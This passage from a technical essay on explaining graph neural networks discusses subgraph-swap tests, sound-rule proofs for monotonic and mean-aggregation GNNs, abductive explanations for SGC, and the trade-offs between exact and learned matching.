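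This is indirect evidence about graph neural networks, but replacing a vector with its cluster's centre is close to what learned matching does when it treats all members of a cluster as the same concept. The experiment would be easy to repeat on a GNN by replacing each node's embedding with its cluster's centre, letting the final layers make a prediction, and comparing it with the original prediction on both familiar and unfamiliar graphs. A large gap would mean the clusters leave out something the network needs for new graphs.

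### A replacement test

A more direct test is to swap the subgraphs that a matcher treats as the same. If they really have the same function in the network, the output should barely change:

1. Choose two subgraphs, A and B, that satisfy the same predicate and attach to the rest of a graph in the same way.
2. Find many host graphs that contain A and weren't used to build the explanation.
3. Replace A with B in each host, leave everything else unchanged, and run the network again.
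4. Repeat this with random subgraphs that don't satisfy the predicate. They should be about the same size as B, because with mean pooling the number of nodes can affect the output.
5. Compare the two sets of changes.

The average change over a set of hosts $H$ is

$$D(A,B) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{G \in H} \big|\,s(G_{A \to B}) - s(G)\,\big|$$

where $s$ is the network's score before it becomes a probability, and $G_{A \to B}$ is the host after the swap. Probabilities are less suitable because they hardly move when they are already near 0 or 1. Dividing $D(A,B)$ by the average change for random swaps gives a ratio. A ratio near 0 means that A and B are interchangeable in these hosts, and a ratio near 1 means that the match is no better than a random choice.

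The table applies the test to the example network. Learned matching treated the nitro, nitroso and amine groups as the same, so the nitro group is A and each of the other two is B in turn. For simplicity, the only random replacements are a carboxyl group and a hydroxyl group (a single oxygen, without its hydrogen). Their sizes differ, so they only roughly meet the size condition. A positive score means "mutagenic".

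| Host | Score with nitro | Change with nitroso | Change with amine | Average change with carboxyl or hydroxyl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methane | 2.28 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 2.42 |
| Ethane | 1.47 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.83 |
| Benzene | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 1.01 |
| Naphthalene | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Average | | 0.16 | 0.42 | 1.49 |

The ratio is 0.10 for nitroso and 0.28 for amine. The matcher therefore correctly groups all three as having something in common for this network, but nitroso is a much closer substitute than amine. Swapping in nitroso reverses the predicted class in one of the four hosts, amine reverses it in two, and the random replacements reverse it every time. If methane were the only host tested, amine would look like an almost perfect substitute.

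The same test can find missed matches. Exact matching treats nitro and nitroso as different, so a low ratio for this pair means exact matching separates groups the network treats alike. A thorough check would sample both pairs that the matcher joins and pairs that it keeps apart.

For LogicXGNN, the test can be simpler. All subgraphs that satisfy one predicate have the same topology, so the swap changes atom types without adding or removing atoms. The grounding rule from an earlier example, "three neighbours, and the centre is nitrogen", still holds if carbons replace both oxygens in a nitro group. This swap lowers the example network's score from 0.42 to 0.16 on benzene and from 0.05 to −0.13 on naphthalene, where the class changes.

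However, changing those oxygens also changes the predicates centred on them, and the full rule may use those predicates to predict the new class correctly. The test should therefore also record whether the rule's prediction changes. The clearest evidence of a bad match is a swap that changes the class the network predicts but leaves every predicate in the rule the same.

### When the swap creates an unnatural graph

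A swap can produce a graph unlike anything in the training data, such as a molecule in which a carbon has five bonds. The network still scores such a graph, but the score may not reflect how it handles real molecules. The random swaps are a partial control because they can create equally strange graphs. If they change the output a lot and the matched swap doesn't, strangeness alone is unlikely to explain the difference. If both change the output a lot, the test can't show whether the cause is a poor match or an unrealistic graph.

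Checking the number of bonds on each atom removes impossible molecules but not unusual ones. A stricter approach uses only real molecules. Medicinal chemists collect "matched molecular pairs", which are two known compounds that differ at a single site, such as nitrobenzene and nitrosobenzene. However, a dataset may contain few pairs for a given predicate, and the available ones reflect what chemists chose to make.

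Retraining the network on the edited graphs would add such graphs to its training data, but the test would then evaluate the retrained network instead of the one being explained.

### Proving a rule for every graph

A replacement test covers only the hosts that someone tries, but for some restricted networks, checking a few small graphs can prove a rule for all possible graphs. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) shows how to do this for networks that predict missing facts in knowledge graphs, which store facts such as "Ana treats Ben" as labelled edges. The GNN computes an embedding for each person or thing, and a scoring function predicts from two embeddings whether a particular edge should exist.

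A rule is sound if the network also predicts everything that the rule concludes, whatever the input graph. Take the rule "if x is a doctor and x treats y, then x knows y". The variables can stand for two different people or for the same person, so there are two cases:

- **Different people:** a graph containing only "a is a doctor" and "a treats b". The network must predict "a knows b".
- **The same person:** a graph containing only "a is a doctor" and "a treats a". The network must predict "a knows a".

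The rule is sound if the network passes both checks and is monotonic, which means that adding facts never lowers a score. Any graph that meets the rule's conditions contains one of these two small graphs, possibly with different names. The extra facts in the larger graph can't lower the score, so the network still makes the prediction.

To make a network monotonic, Morris and colleagues set negative weights to zero after every training step. The network must combine the vectors of a node's neighbours by taking the largest values or adding them up, and its score must never fall when an embedding's entries rise. Most existing GNNs don't meet these conditions, so the proof can't be applied to them after training. The rules also can't contain NOT, except to require that two variables differ, which excludes explanations such as "pattern A and not pattern B".

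The table shows the results for one scoring function, RESCAL, in networks that take the maximum over neighbours. Accuracy is a percentage on the test set. The ranking score is the area under the precision-recall curve on the validation set. It ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how well the network ranks true facts above false ones, regardless of the cutoff. The last column counts the sound rules with one condition.

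| Dataset | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, monotonic | Ranking, standard | Ranking, monotonic | Sound rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN-hier | 92.7 | 88.6 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 104 of 605 |
| WN-sym | 96.1 | 94.3 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 42 of 605 |
| WN-cup_nmhier | 78.0 | 73.2 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 31 of 605 |
| fb237v1 | 58.8 | 91.0 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 4,797 of 162,000 |
| WN18RRv1 | 91.5 | 95.8 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 52 of 405 |
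| nellv1 | 58.9 | 70.6 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 144 of 980 |

Morris and colleagues conclude that the restriction usually does little harm and sometimes helps, but the monotonic network has worse ranking scores on all six datasets. On fb237v1, the standard network accepted 96.5% of the true facts, and only 55% of the facts it accepted were true. This suggests that its cutoff was too low, which would exaggerate the monotonic network's advantage in accuracy. Morris and colleagues suggest instead that the standard networks overfit the validation facts.

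The work needed for a proof depends on the number of variables. Three variables can be equal or different in 5 ways, and six variables in 203. Searching for rules is the larger problem. The search covered rules with up to two conditions, but only one condition on fb237v1, where there were too many possible pairs.

A sound rule can also be useless. With another scoring function, NAM, 970 of the 980 one-condition rules for nellv1 were sound because the network predicted almost everything. The network found all the true facts in the test set, but only 52% of its predictions were right. The proofs were correct, and finding so many sound rules showed that the network was predicting too much.

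### Why averaging makes proofs harder

Networks that average over a node's neighbours aren't monotonic, even without negative weights, because an extra neighbour can lower the average. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) shows how little one can prove about these networks with monotonic rules, whose conclusions still hold when facts are added.

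Suppose the rule "if a node has an oxygen neighbour, it belongs to class 1" is sound for such a network. It must still hold when the node has one oxygen neighbour and a million neighbours without any label. The oxygen then has almost no effect on the average, so the network must also predict class 1 for a node whose only neighbour has no label. The oxygen condition is therefore unnecessary, and the simpler rule "if a node has a neighbour, it belongs to class 1" is also sound.

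Morris and Horrocks prove that simpler sound rules cover every sound rule in a broad family that uses AND, OR and minimum counts. The simpler rules mention only the node's own labels and which types of edge it has. Each needs one test graph, in which the node has the required labels and edges and its single neighbour has no labels.

A sound rule must hold for every graph, including graphs that could never be molecules, so a rule that is useful in chemistry can fail to be sound. For example, "a nitrogen with at least two oxygen neighbours is mutagenic" can't be sound for a network that averages over neighbours unless the oxygens are irrelevant, because enough other neighbours would dilute their effect. The rule could still be true of every real molecule, since a nitrogen never has a million neighbours.

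For some averaging networks, no set of first-order rules reproduces the network's predictions on every graph. Morris and Horrocks construct a network that accepts a node when at least half of its neighbours have a certain label, a condition that first-order logic can't express.

### Explanations that guarantee one prediction

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features of a single input that guarantees the network's prediction, whatever values the other features take. Cavalcante and Rocha compute such sets for simple graph convolution (SGC), which spreads features across the graph in a fixed way and then applies one linear classifier. Because both steps are linear, each word in the paper being classified or in the papers around it adds a fixed amount to the predicted class's lead over a rival class.

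Let $\delta_i$ be the amount for word $i$, and let $S$ be the words that the explanation keeps. The worst possible lead is

$$\text{margin}(S) = \sum_{i \in S} \delta_i + \sum_{i \notin S} \min(0, \delta_i)$$

The second sum is calculated as if every helpful word outside $S$ disappeared and every harmful one stayed. If the margin is zero or positive for every rival class, $S$ is sufficient.

Suppose four words contribute 3, 2, 1 and −1.5. The method starts with all four and tries to remove each in turn. Without the 3, the worst lead is 2 + 1 − 1.5 = 1.5, so that word can be removed. Removing the 2 as well would leave 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so it must be kept. The other two can be removed, and the explanation is the single word worth 2. Starting from the other end of the list would give the single word worth 3. Both are correct minimal explanations, so a word missing from an explanation may still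 affect the network's output.

The guarantee covers removing words that are present, but not adding words or changing the links between papers. It also applies only to SGC with yes-or-no features. Cavalcante and Rocha plan to extend the method by training an SGC to imitate other GNNs, but the guarantee would then hold only for the imitating SGC.

The number of operations needed to compute an explanation grows with the square of the number of words that could affect a node. In PubMed, a network of medical papers, the average explanation contained 629 node-word pairs and the largest contained 45,288. The largest would need at least four billion operations. Keeping a running total of the margin would make the number of operations grow in proportion to the number of words instead, but an explanation of that size would still be too long to read.

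Cavalcante and Rocha get global rules by training a decision tree on conditions such as "this word, two steps away, is part of the node's explanation". They acknowledge that these rules are not guaranteed to be sufficient. On Cora, a citation network, 77 such rules agreed with the SGC on 90.7% of test nodes, while LogicXGNN's 318 rules agreed on 78.6%.

That comparison favours the abductive rules. A node's explanation depends on the class that the network predicted for it, so the words it contains give the decision tree some information about that class. Applying the abductive rules to a new paper also requires first running the network and computing the paper's explanation, whereas LogicXGNN's grounding rules need only the graph and its features. A fairer test would apply both sets of rules to the original words.

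### The remaining risks on each side

Exact matching can leave out subgraphs that the network treats like the pattern. Its defenders can reply that these omissions are easy to find and repair. If a missed match affects the result, the rule disagrees with the network, and a reader can examine the molecule and add its group to the rule with OR. A chemist can still check each match by hand.

The reply is weaker when the rule predicts the right class by default, because the omission then causes no disagreement. Exact matching can also draw distinctions that the network can't make. Armgaan and colleagues acknowledge that subgraphs are easier to read than computation trees but further from what a GNN computes.

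Learned matching can merge subgraphs that the network treats differently, as the amine example shows. It can also hide the network's mistakes. Since a standard network can't distinguish the oxygen in ethylene oxide from those in 1,4-dioxane, learned matching would put them in one cluster. If the explanation displays only ethylene oxide, a chemist may conclude that the network recognises epoxides, when it has confused them with a much less worrying structure.

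Supporters of learned matching can reply that an explanation should reproduce the network's confusions, because they are part of its behaviour. In this example the cluster is accurate but the picture of it is misleading, so the explanation should show more of the cluster's members. LogicXGNN helps by showing the five most common subgraphs, but it leaves out the rare ones, where an unexpected confusion is most likely to go unnoticed. Readers would have a better chance of finding such a confusion if the explanation also showed a few random members and those whose replacement changes the network's output the most.
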